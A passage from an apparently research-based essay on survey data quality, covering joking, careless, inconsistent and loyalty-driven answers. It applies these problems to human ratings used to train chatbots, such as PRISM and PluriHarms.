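*Potentially faulty data spotted in surveys of drug use and other behaviors* (Cimpian, 2023) covers more than 12,800 students surveyed in the 2018–19 school year. The team gave suspicious answers less weight instead of deleting them. Warning signs included claims of eating carrots at least four times a day or being impossibly tall. Before the correction, LGBQ boys seemed three times as likely as heterosexual boys to use steroids and four times as likely to inject drugs. After it, both differences disappeared. But LGBQ students were still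 about twice as likely as heterosexual students to be bullied at school and two to three times as likely to have thoughts of suicide.

Part of the explanation is that false answers distort rare outcomes most. If the outcome in the worked example were true of 30 per cent of people rather than 5, the group would appear at 44 per cent and everyone else at 30.4, so the group's rate would look about one and a half times as high instead of more than four times. Jokers may also find it less fun to claim to be bullied than to claim to inject heroin.

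The rarity of the answer may also explain why the gap in suicidal thoughts shrank in the 2014 study but not in the later ones. The 2014 figures covered students who *frequently* thought about suicide, an extreme answer that only about 1 per cent of students outside the transgender group gave. The later figures covered students who had considered it at all, which is far more common. In a 2026 replication of the 2011 study, which FORRT's *Inequities in Educational and Psychological Outcomes Between LGBTQ and Straight Students* records as successful, 57 per cent of lesbian, gay and bisexual students and 85 per cent of straight students said they had not considered suicide, leaving 43 and 15 per cent who did not say this. If the true rate were 15 per cent in both groups, jokers would have to make up a third of the students who said they were lesbian, gay or bisexual to create this gap, even if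 every joker claimed to be suicidal. That is almost three times the share of LGBQ students whom the 2014 screen flagged.

### Whether the screens remove the wrong people

Phillips, Felt and colleagues, in *A Response to Cimpian and Timmer (2020)*, argued that a student whom the screens flag for several unusual answers may have an unusual life. Three of the warning signs in Cimpian's work were pregnancy, carrying a gun to school and asthma, and other research has linked all three to being a sexual minority. A screen built on them would remove more real sexual-minority students than heterosexual ones. It would also tend to remove the minority students with the most problems, so the gap in problems between the two groups would shrink even if nobody had been joking.

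Two of the critics had published with Cimpian on mischievous answers, and they agreed that some students joke. But they argued that the evidence could not show how many. Nobody had interviewed the flagged students about their motives, and confusing questions, poor reading, fatigue or data entry errors can also produce strange answers. There was no clear reason to choose one cutoff for removing people over another, and in one study the gaps changed significantly only after researchers had removed 10 to 20 per cent of the data. A smaller gap also does not prove that a screen works unless the true gap is already known to be small.

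Cimpian's later results answer part of this. If the screen mainly removed minority students with hard lives, the gaps in bullying and suicidal thoughts should have shrunk along with the gap in drug use, but they did not. Eating carrots four times a day is also a safer warning sign than pregnancy, because it has no obvious connection to being gay. But a screen could still remove real drug users in particular, since some troubled teenagers may really both carry a gun and use cocaine. Comparing results with and without suspected jokers is therefore more useful for giving a range than for correcting the estimate. In the 2014 data, a cautious estimate of the gap in cocaine use is 4 to 12 points, probably nearer to 4.

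Jessica Fish and Stephen Russell also rechecked the Add Health data. As they explain in The Conversation's *Are jokesters screwing up our data on gay teenagers*, they compared teenagers' answers with those of their parents and looked for improbable combinations of ten rare traits. They classed fewer than 2 per cent of the teenagers as mischievous, and teenagers who reported same-sex attraction were no more likely than others to be in that group. According to Add Health's summary, five of the six gaps between teenagers who reported same-sex attraction and their peers remained, including the one in cocaine use. The exception was suicidal thoughts among boys attracted to both sexes.

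This is nearly the reverse of Cimpian's pattern. The setting may partly explain this, since Phillips and colleagues suggest that people joke less in surveys at home than at school. The question was also different, and a teenager looking for a laugh in a classroom may be more tempted to choose the label "gay" than to give a joke answer about romantic attraction. Whatever the reason, researchers can't assume that a correction that suits one survey will suit another.

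### The lizardman constant

Adults also give absurd answers. In 2013 Public Policy Polling, an American polling company, asked people by automated phone call whether reptiles that take human form controlled the world. Four per cent said yes, and another 7 per cent were not sure. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested in *Lizardman's Constant Is 4%*, on Slate Star Codex, that few of the 4 per cent believed it. Some had probably pressed the wrong key or gone along with the pollster, and others were annoyed at the interruption or having fun.

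Alexander proposed asking a control question, such as whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus, and subtracting the share of people who say yes from the other results. In the same poll, 13 per cent had called Obama the Antichrist. Subtracting 4 points left 9 per cent who might have meant it, at least as a way of expressing dislike. The subtraction works only if false "yes" answers are equally common on both questions. People who always press 1 meet this condition because they say yes to both, but a joke about the Antichrist might appeal to Obama's opponents much more than one about lizards.

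The name "constant" is therefore misleading. *Lizardman Constant in Surveys*, a long collection of examples, reports that 4 per cent of respondents said they had been decapitated, 5 per cent of atheists said they believed in God, and 1 to 2 per cent of a British pollster's respondents regularly said during the pandemic that they had not heard of coronavirus. In Pew's submarine experiment, the figure was 12 per cent among respondents under 30. These answers come from people who are joking, confused, hurried or mistaken, and the mix varies with the question, the audience and how the survey reaches people.

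Results below 4 per cent are not always noise, although readers sometimes take the phrase as a rule that they are. Add Health's home interviews put the share of young people using an artificial limb at 0.12 per cent, which is believable, while the 1.36 per cent from the school questionnaire was mostly false. Alexander made the narrower claim that polls give only a weak signal about very unpopular beliefs, because even a little noise can drown it out.

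### The Moral Machine's audience

The Moral Machine had many of the conditions that encourage joking. According to *Inside the Moral Machine*, by Awad and Dsouza, its creators set out to build a survey "engineered to encourage sharing, and modeled on personality quizzes". It crashed half an hour after opening in June 2016. In October it reached the front page of Reddit twice, and later waves of visitors came from news coverage, Japanese Twitter, the Russian network VK and the fans of online entertainers, such as the video-maker Jacksepticeye, who filmed themselves playing it.

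People who play for an audience have a reason to make the funny choice, and fans who try the game afterwards may copy them. But the reactions Awad and Dsouza describe were often earnest. Reddit users proposed rules such as minimising harm or making passengers bear the risk, and several wrote ranked lists of rules. Others asked why the car could not just stop. Entertainers grew more troubled as each new dilemma undermined the rule they had worked out from the last. These reactions came from people who chose to comment, so they do not show how common joking was, but many people who came for entertainment evidently took the questions seriously.

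The entertainers' trouble is also a reason not to assume that inconsistent answers are jokes. A visitor who saves the larger group in the second dilemma and the smaller one in the tenth may be joking, or may be answering sincerely but have changed their rule between the two.

Jokers would have a limited effect on the site's main results. If 1 per cent of clicks came from people who always killed the younger group, an average marginal component effect of 0.49 among everyone else would fall to 0.475 overall. That shift is about three times what the same number of random clicks would cause, but the preference for the young would still be clear. Jokers could distort the results much more for a small country or a small group in the optional survey. For example, fifty jokers claiming to be over 90 could outnumber the real respondents of that age.

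### Humans against pets as a gauge

With no attention checks, an analyst can roughly estimate the share of false answers from how often visitors saved the pets in dilemmas that set humans against pets, since very few people would sincerely say that a dog's life matters more than a human's. In the published results, the preference for humans was a little under 0.6, so visitors saved the pets about one time in five.

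A fifth of the answers would be false if every sincere visitor saved the humans and every false answer was a deliberate vote for the pets. If the false answers were instead random, two fifths would be false, because half of those answers would happen to save the humans. Both figures are almost certainly far too high, since a sincere visitor can have good reasons to let the humans die.

One Reddit user thought the exercise was stupid because "The car should never change its track". That is a moral rule, and a visitor who followed it consistently would kill whoever was straight ahead. The side that required a swerve was random, so this visitor would kill the humans in about half of the pet dilemmas, as often as someone flipping a coin. Other visitors may have thought that pedestrians crossing illegally, or passengers, should bear the risk even when the alternative was killing pets.

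The weak preference for staying on course, 0.06, suggests how much the first rule can explain. If 6 per cent of visitors never swerved and everyone else ignored the car's direction, the rule would account for 3 of the 20 percentage points by which visitors favoured pets. It could account for more if some other visitors always swerved, since the two habits would cancel out in the average. The rest would still be a mixture of jokes, careless clicks, other rules and real affection for animals. The gauge also misses a joker who always saves humans over pets but always runs over the elderly.

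Whole sessions would be more informative than the average. A person who never swerves stays on course in all 13 dilemmas, while someone flipping a coin does so only once in 8,192 sessions. A visitor who saves pets whichever way the car is heading, one person rather than five, and criminals rather than doctors looks much more like a joker. Even then, as Phillips and colleagues pointed out about the school surveys, an unusual pattern can come from an unusual but sincere person.

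### Small groups and open projects in AI training

Small groups matter more as AI developers try to learn how moral views differ between people. PRISM's 1,500 respondents came from 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. Suppose 19 people in one country rate a response 70 out of 100 and one joker rates it 1. The joker's rating lowers the country's average by about 3.5 points, but lowers the average over all 1,500 people by less than 0.05 points. If each country contributed equally, a developer who trained a separate model for each country would give that joker 75 times as much influence as a developer who trained one model on everyone.

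PRISM may have fewer jokers than a classroom. Most of the detailed evidence on joking comes from unpaid teenagers, who often had friends sitting nearby. One 14-year-old told MPR News that some classmates "would joke through the entire thing". Adults on a platform such as Prolific work alone and can lose their fee if a researcher rejects their answers.

Public websites and volunteer projects are closer to the classroom in this respect. When Delphi was open to the public, anyone could type in an outrageous situation to see its verdict. These questions affect training only if developers reuse them, or the visitors' reactions, as data. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot, was more exposed because volunteers wrote conversations and rated one another's contributions. A joker could write a bad response and also rate other people's jokes highly. The risk would be greatest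 in languages with few volunteers, where there are fewer sincere ratings to outweigh the false ones.

An online survey of climate sceptics shows how few respondents can produce a survey's main finding. The survey found that sceptics were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, but it was shared mainly on climate blogs that accepted the scientific consensus, so few sceptics took part. Scott Alexander recounts on Slate Star Codex that critics traced nearly all of the correlation to a few respondents, most of whom had chosen the most extreme option on every question about the climate and about conspiracies. Alexander suspected that these respondents were opponents of the sceptics trying to make them look foolish, but they could also have been sceptics who answered sincerely.

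## Careless answers and answers with no settled view behind them

People who pick the most extreme option on every question, as a few did in the climate survey, may be clicking down one column to finish quickly rather than joking or expressing a strong opinion. Carelessness is harder to recognise than joking because careless answers are seldom absurd, and people who are trying their best can give similar answers if they have no opinion on the question.

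### Ways of answering without thinking

Some careless respondents click at random, some give the same answer throughout, and some favour answers in a particular position, such as the left-hand picture or the top of a list. Others read the question but take the first answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, expect more satisficing when a question needs a lot of thought and people have little motivation to give it. Such respondents may choose a neutral midpoint, pick an option at random or abandon the survey.

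A satisficing respondent, who takes the first acceptable option, can look careful. When choosing the better of two chatbot responses, this person rejects one that is rude or dangerous and appears to have judged well. If both are acceptable, they choose whichever they read first. Their errors occur mostly in close comparisons, so questions with an obvious answer will not reveal them.

Asking a question twice exposes some of these habits but not others. Someone who picks between two options at random will contradict themselves half the time. Someone who always picks the left one will look perfectly consistent if the options stay in place, but will contradict themselves every time if the options swap sides.

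People who favour one position are not always being lazy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned its position, and they explained their choices by citing differences that did not exist.

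### Careless answers about political violence

Research on political violence shows how much careless answers can matter on a moral question. Several American surveys asked how justified it would be for the respondent's own party to use violence to advance its goals. The five options ran from "Not at all" to "A great deal", with no midpoint or "don't know". The researchers counted every answer above "Not at all" as support, so random answers would have inflated the result because four of the five options counted as support.

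Westwood and colleagues ran four experiments in 2021 to test whether something like this had happened. In the first three, respondents read a news story about a violent attack, then had to name the state where it took place, which appeared in both the headline and the text. The team classed those who answered correctly as engaged and those who answered incorrectly as disengaged. Everyone then said whether the attacker was justified. In the January and April surveys, the team had already removed people who failed an earlier attention check or rushed through, so the disengaged group did not include the most obviously careless respondents.

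| Politically motivated attack in the story | Failed the test | "Justified", among those who failed | "Justified", among those who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car into political opponents (January) | 31% | 38% | 12% |
| Murder (April) | 19% | 34% | 4% |
| The same murder, with a different survey panel (November) | 19% | 28% | 6% |

If some of those who failed chose at random between the two answers and the rest answered like those who passed, about two thirds must have chosen at random when asked whether the driver in the car attack was justified. When asked whether he should face criminal charges, 80 per cent of the same group said yes, compared with 93 per cent of those who passed, which puts the share of random answers at only 30 per cent. It takes less thought to decide whether someone who hits people with a car should face charges than whether he was justified. In the fourth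 experiment, respondents chose a sentence for a man already convicted of a named crime, and most of the difference between the groups disappeared. The share of random answers therefore depends on the question as well as on who answers it.

Earlier estimates of support for partisan violence had a median of 18.5 per cent, while Westwood and colleagues' estimates had a median of 2.9 per cent. Careless answers explain only part of this gap, because the two sets of estimates also came from different questions. When the November survey asked a version of the older, general question, 23 per cent of all respondents and 19 per cent of those who passed the test supported violence. But at most 3 per cent of those who passed supported the suspect in the murder story. Leaving out the disengaged lowered support by 4 points, and asking about a definite act lowered it by about 16 more. In January, leaving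 them out lowered support on the general question further, from 32 to 21 per cent. Much of the remaining support probably came from sincere people who took "violence" to mean something less than murder.

Careless respondents also made the link between support for violence and an aggressive personality look stronger than it was. On the general question, the estimated gap in support between the least and most aggressive people was 82 percentage points. It fell to 67 points when the team excluded disengaged respondents, and to 20 when it also used its more specific question. People who failed the test made up an unusually large share of those with high aggression scores, so the same people inflated both measures, as joking respondents also do.

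In *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, Kalmoe and Mason defended the general question, which they had helped popularize. They agreed that researchers should exclude truly inattentive people but thought the test was a poor way to find them. The state was a minor detail in a passage of about 100 words, and Westwood and colleagues' own appendix had mixed up the states. Aggressive people are more likely both to miss such details and to endorse violence, so a respondent could fail the test and still mean what they said.

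Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, in *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, answered that they had also calculated how high support could be with the disengaged included, and that an independent team had found the same upward bias using a different check and different questions. The original results also suggest that those who failed the test did not, as a group, hold strong views about political violence, though some may well have been sincere. Sincere approval of violence should depend on the kind of violence, but they called the murder justified almost as often as the car attack. They also called the car attack justified slightly more often when the story gave no political motive, 44 per cent against 38.

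### People with no opinion, and opinions formed on the spot

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the earlier and later answers were barely related (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). Many people apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering a "don't know" option can greatly change the results of such surveys.

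Suppose a share *s* of people have a settled view and never change their answer, while everyone else flips a coin each time. Two answers to a two-way question will then match with probability

s + (1 − s)/2

If 80 per cent of answers match, *s* is 60 per cent. But people don't divide neatly into those with a settled view and those without one. Someone who would choose A three times out of four leans towards A, yet two of their answers would match only 62.5 per cent of the time. A moderate match rate can therefore come from a minority with no opinion or from a larger number with weak opinions.

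The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often have no ready-made ranking of their options and construct one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, so the way of asking affects the answer. People may choose A over B but rate B higher, and they react differently to a 90 per cent chance of survival than to a 10 per cent chance of death. A respondent judging whether a chatbot should explain how people misuse a drug may picture a worried parent on Monday and a curious teenager on Tuesday, and give different but sincere answers.

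An answer like this reports the view the person holds at that moment, so it is not contaminated. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that it carries some information, because if someone prefers A to B in 75 per cent of contexts, a developer can reasonably treat that as a weak preference. A non-attitude carries no such information, but a developer who has asked only once, with one wording, cannot tell the two apart.

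A written explanation may not show whether an answer reflects a settled view either. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people on Prolific chose the better of two chatbot responses and then explained their choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. They noticed only 9 per cent of these swaps. One person chose an accurate account of why people call Lucifer the morning star, but after the swap praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it wrongly called Lucifer a planet.

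People who missed the swap may not have chosen at random. They saw only one response on the explanation page, and they may have forgotten the details or trusted the label. In similar experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps, which suggests that they hold such views more firmly than opinions about unfamiliar text. Still, people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made, so a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone weighed the options.

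Sometimes a question does not let people express the view they hold. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked chatbot responses as acceptable or not instead of choosing the best one. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts, and a majority accepted at least two responses on 79 per cent of the prompts. Chua and colleagues take this as a sign that several culturally grounded answers can be valid at once. But respondents accepted 65 per cent of all responses, and accepting responses at that rate regardless of content would have produced the same result on about 80 per cent of prompts. The study still shows that people often find more than one response acceptable. If they had been required to pick one, some of their choices would have recorded a preference they barely held.

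### The same kidney dilemmas in ten sessions

Asking people the same question again is the most direct way to find out whether they have a settled moral view. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the layout shuffled to make them harder to recognise. Three of these were meant to be easy and three to divide opinion. In one of the divisive pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years, while the second would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three.

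Boerstler and colleagues ran two versions of the study and analysed only the people who completed at least half of the task, 19 in the smaller study and 52 in the larger. For each pair, they measured how often a person departed from their own more frequent choice. In the larger study, people did so about 1 per cent of the time or less on the easy pairs and 12 to 14 per cent of the time on the divisive ones. In the smaller study, the rate was 10 per cent on the one truly divisive pair. They summarise the rate on controversial pairs as 10 to 18 per cent.

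These rates understate how often two answers from the same person conflict. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time will give different answers on two occasions with probability 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or 24 per cent. That is close to the rate at which respondents contradicted themselves within minutes in Clayton and colleagues' experiments. For the group as a whole, 24 per cent is an upper limit, because some people always made the same choice on a pair while others chose almost at random.

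Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the changes. The same people were almost perfectly consistent on the easy pairs, and the team excluded every session with a failed attention check. In the larger study, participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2 per cent of the time, so accidental clicks are also unlikely to be the cause. On the divisive pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 for the rest. A distracted person may also take longer, but people wavered most when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority, which suggests that they found the choice difficult.

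Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73 per cent for models of different people. Some of the disagreement came from the method, since models of an imaginary participant who followed fixed rules agreed only 89 per cent of the time.

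*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up with 404 people, who departed from their usual choice between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, again more often on harder pairs. Some people relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. A developer should prefer their later answers if they had worked out what mattered most to them, but their earlier answers if they had grown tired and taken a shortcut. A developer cannot tell which happened from the choices alone, and Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well. Given Wu's experiment, it would be unwise to rely on those reasons alone.

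People also waver on questions unrelated to kidneys. In an earlier study that Boerstler and colleagues cite, 8 to 20 per cent of participants changed their minds about whether someone should sacrifice a few people to save others. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one response much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. They could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been ties rather than reversals.

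The researchers responded by testing their model only on the stronger preferences. This makes the test more reliable but leaves out close calls, which show the most about how people weigh competing considerations.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Few datasets for training chatbots include repeat answers from the same person to the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, where people rated chatbot responses, and for near-repeats in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were. The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale.

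By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent. The median respondent's rate was 56 per cent in PRISM and 37 per cent in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is routine rather than the fault of a few unreliable people.

Many of the inconsistent PRISM pairs have a more ordinary explanation. The two prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the chatbot's responses were also identical in only 65 of those. In the other 70, people gave different scores to different responses, as the task asked.

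The same problem probably affects the figure for the median respondent. When Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM more widely, they found 43,933 pairs with similar prompts and an inconsistency rate of 55 per cent, close to the median of 56 per cent and well above the original 20 per cent. In each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations, up to four models answered the same opening message. Four answers make six pairs, so the opening messages alone could supply about 48,000 pairs with the same prompt and different responses. If such pairs dominate the wider search, most of the apparent inconsistency comes from people liking one answer more than another.

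The result also depends on the 15-point threshold, which Ghafouri and colleagues chose as roughly one standard deviation of the differences between a person's paired ratings. When they instead required a gap of two standard deviations, calculated separately for each person, the rate in the widest set of pairs fell from 54 to 21 per cent in PRISM and from 37 to 15 per cent in PluriHarms.

All 673 of the PluriHarms observations came from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs, one request was more harmful than the other. For example, one asked for a story about children tormenting a cat, and the other asked for the cat's injuries and decline as well, so a 15-point gap between their ratings may reflect careful reading. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that counted only gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests, or gaps of more than 15 points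 in the wrong direction between unequal ones. This reduced the rate from 36 per cent to 11.6 per cent, which is a better estimate of how often people contradicted themselves.

People rated one of the three equivalent pairs much more consistently than the other two. Only 5 per cent gave ratings more than 30 points apart to two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives, compared with 22 per cent for two questions about finding weaknesses in software and 24 per cent for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first reactor request 100 and the second 0.

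The average ratings of the two software questions were almost equal, at 48 and 49, so the individual swings cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65. The first request referred to ignoring alarms and the second to maximising power output, which some people may have read as a legitimate engineering goal. If so, they were judging two requests that meant different things to them.

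### Forty-four repeated ratings

For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues took the 44 inconsistent pairs in PRISM in which the same person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The team judged why each pair differed from the type of content, the quality of the response, the pattern of scores and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference.

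The researchers classed 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, four as measurement artefacts and one as a real view that had not yet settled. In one case they called a non-attitude, a person had rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another person gave a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The artefacts included a response that merely repeated the prompt, which one person rated 1 and 47. The person probably had not read it when giving the 47.

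These labels are interpretations, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. The scores for the greeting could also have come from a careless movement of the slider or from comparison with other responses, since people in PRISM often rated several at once and might score the same greeting higher when the alternatives were poor. The team labelled all 18 pairs with generic content as non-attitudes, but they had relied partly on the content to decide whether a preference was plausible, so this result does little to confirm the labels.

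The sample is also small, and only four of its 44 pairs concerned ethical or political values. The team classed none of those four as non-attitudes; three were constructed preferences and the fourth was the unsettled view. The 57 per cent labelled as non-attitudes is a share of the inconsistent pairs, not of all ratings, because the team examined only ratings that had changed.

### Strict and lenient respondents

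Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether less consistent people give different harm ratings. They used another measure of consistency, based on themes such as self-harm or privacy. They calculated how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, then divided this by how much the same number of ratings would vary if drawn at random from all of that person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rated requests on the same theme much more alike than requests in general.

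In PluriHarms, the half of respondents with the lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half did. The correlation between a person's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues treat a low ratio as a sign of real preferences, so they conclude that unstable judgments make the combined ratings more lenient.

Differences in how finely people distinguish between requests could also explain the result. Suppose two people rate five requests about self-harm, ranging from a question about warning signs to a demand for instructions. One considers the whole subject dangerous and gives 85, 90, 90, 95 and 100, an average of 92. The other distinguishes between the requests and gives 10, 30, 60, 90 and 100, an average of 58. The second person's ratings vary far more within the theme, and dividing by overall variation may not remove the difference.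 That person would then count as less consistent and more lenient, despite perhaps having read the requests more closely.

Carelessness could produce the same correlation. Random slider positions average about 50 and vary as much within a theme as across themes, so someone who clicks at random would also seem inconsistent, and lenient on requests that most people consider harmful. The correlation cannot show whether the more or the less consistent half is right. Removing the less consistent half would improve the data if careless people caused the 13-point gap, but would make it worse if people who make finer distinctions caused it.

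Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels to see how much the difference could matter. They repeatedly drew five respondents for each request and called the request harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of requests. In their appendix, they report that 17 verdicts changed when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

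If the simulation covered all 150 requests in PluriHarms, 17 changes would be 11 per cent and the two counts together would be 18.7 per cent, so the published figure seems to include changes from both kinds of filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues compared each half with the full group rather than with halves chosen at random. Some verdicts on closely divided requests would probably have changed whichever half they removed. They leave open whether filtering people this way would make a better reward model.

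### Whether inattention explains the inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that people were not paying attention. They say the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with the wording and content of the prompt. They give no figures with this argument, but their other results support part of it. Everyone in the final PluriHarms sample had passed three attention checks. The ratios also varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of very inconsistent people, and age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted them.

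The Goldman Sachs questions give a rough upper limit on random clicking. Two random positions on a 100-point slider are more than 30 points apart 49 per cent of the time. Only 5 per cent of people had a gap that large on these questions, so no more than about 10 per cent can have been clicking at random. At that rate, random clicking would account for about 5 of the 24 percentage points on the reactor requests.

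Hasty reading is harder to rule out. A person can see at a glance that a question about bank executives is harmless, but has to read a technical request about a reactor closely to understand it. Someone who skims might therefore pass the attention checks, rate the easy items well and still contradict themselves on the difficult ones, as a careful person with no settled view might.

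## Misreporting to look good, show loyalty or steer the result

A respondent who reads every word and has a firm opinion may still deliberately give an answer that doesn't match it. Attention checks do not catch such people.

### Hiding an unpopular view

Social desirability is the pull towards an answer that other people would approve of. Suppose 20 per cent of respondents think a chatbot should write insulting jokes about a religion on request, but a quarter of those who think so deny it. The measured share will be 15 per cent, however many people take part.

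Researchers estimate how many people hide a sensitive view by asking about it in a way that conceals each person's answer. In a list experiment, they show three harmless statements to a random half of the sample and the same three plus the sensitive one to the other half. Everybody reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.3 and 1.5, about 20 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. Researchers then subtract the share who admit to the view when asked directly to estimate the share who hide it.

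Atsusaka and Stevenson (2021), in *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents*, examine another indirect method. A survey on corruption in Costa Rica gave people two statements: that they would bribe a police officer to avoid paying a traffic ticket, and that their mother's birthday fell in October, November or December. People said only whether exactly one statement was true, or else both or neither. Nobody can tell from this who would pay a bribe. But about a quarter of mothers have birthdays in those months, so if *a* is the share who would pay,

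share answering "both or neither" = 0.25*a* + 0.75(1 − *a*)

If 65 per cent choose "both or neither", *a* is 20 per cent.

The question is confusing, and confused people tend to answer at random. Estimates of the share who do so in such surveys run from 12 to 30 per cent. If 20 per cent answered at random and nobody would pay a bribe, "both or neither" would come to 70 per cent instead of 75, and the formula would put *a* at 10 per cent. So when an indirect question gives a higher estimate for an unpopular view than a direct one, the difference may come from confusion rather than greater honesty. Random answers also pull the estimates from list experiments towards 50 per cent. Atsusaka and Stevenson propose adding a second question of the same form about something whose true frequency is known, ideally zero, and using the error on that question to work out how many people answered at random.

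These methods estimate the share of a group that holds a view, but not what any one person thinks. An organisation could use them to check whether the public really supports a principle that few people would openly oppose. They are much less practical for human feedback, where a developer needs thousands of individual choices between responses.

### Answers given out of loyalty

In expressive responding, people give an answer they know is false to support their side. It is hard to prove, because a partisan who gives a wrong answer may believe it. To show it, researchers need a question that hardly anyone could sincerely get wrong.

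After Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that it had drawn the largest audience ever, although photographs showed a much bigger crowd at Barack Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, surveyed 1,388 American adults within days of the event. They asked half the respondents which photograph came from which inauguration, and the other half which photograph had more people in it.

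| Share giving the wrong answer | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph is from which inauguration? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

Wrong answers to the first question could reflect either loyalty or guesswork. Someone who had never seen the photographs might honestly assume that the bigger crowd was their own candidate's, a habit related to what the review *Expressive Survey Responding* calls "congenial inference". Honest mistakes are much less likely on the second question. If carelessness and joking explain the 2 or 3 per cent of wrong answers from everyone else, loyalty probably explains about 12 of the 15 percentage points among Trump voters. Conditions were close to ideal for answers driven by loyalty, since the dispute was fresh and a false answer had no penalty. A 2023 replication by Ross and Levy,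 which FORRT's *Misinformation or Expressive Responding?* records as successful, found a smaller effect.

Paying for correct answers gives people who know the right answer a reason to give it. In 2015, Bullock and colleagues and Prior and colleagues each tested this with political questions. Graham and Yair (2022) write in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* that such payments have a better record of reducing expressive responding than appeals to honesty.

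Graham and Yair found that some answers that seem expressive are sincere. In four surveys totalling 13,897 responses, they studied the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. They tried two appeals to honesty, a list experiment, and two ways of letting people voice related feelings separately. None of the five significantly changed how many people endorsed the claim, and no estimated effect among Republicans exceeded 2 percentage points. They also let people bet on whether Trump would be president on a given date. In November 2020, about 80 per cent of the Republicans who predicted that he would overturn the result appeared to be sincere. In July 2021, more than 90 per cent of those who predicted his reinstatement did.

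Garrett, Bond and Nisbet (2025), in *Self-Reported Exposure and Beliefs About Misinformation Across a U.S. Presidential Election Cycle*, studied the same election by surveying a group of people eight times. They too concluded that people believe the falsehoods they report, according to *Do People Really Believe the Election Falsehoods They Share?*, a summary from Nisbet's research centre, CCPP.

The share of loyal but false answers evidently depends on the question. People don't need to pretend when they already believe what their side says, which is probably common on moral questions. But moral questions have no equivalent of the two photographs, so the share is much harder to measure for them.

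Graham and Yair describe a related habit, response substitution, that could easily affect ratings of chatbots. A diner who had good food and terrible service may give the food a low score if the survey has no question about service. Similarly, someone who finds a chatbot's tone preachy may rate its response as harmful because the survey has no question about tone. Adding a question about tone is an easy precaution.

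### Why accuracy payments do not work for moral questions

Researchers can pay for correct answers only if they know which answers are correct, and contested moral questions have no agreed answer. Even on factual questions, Graham and Yair warn, respondents who think the researcher has a different idea of the truth will say what they expect the researcher to believe. On a moral question, payment could reward little besides guessing the researcher's view. Bets on who would be president avoided this problem because the outcome became known, but no later event settles whether an act was wrong.

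A researcher could pay people for correctly guessing what most others think, since a survey can check their guesses. This would suit the well-being questions in ETHICS, but not questions about people's own moral views.

### Exaggerating to move an average

Suppose five people rate the harm of a request at 20, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The mean is 48, which the strictest person considers too low. This person can raise the mean to 54 by answering 100 instead of 70. Raising it to 70 would require a rating of 180, so answering 100, the top of the scale, brings the mean as close to 70 as this person can get it.

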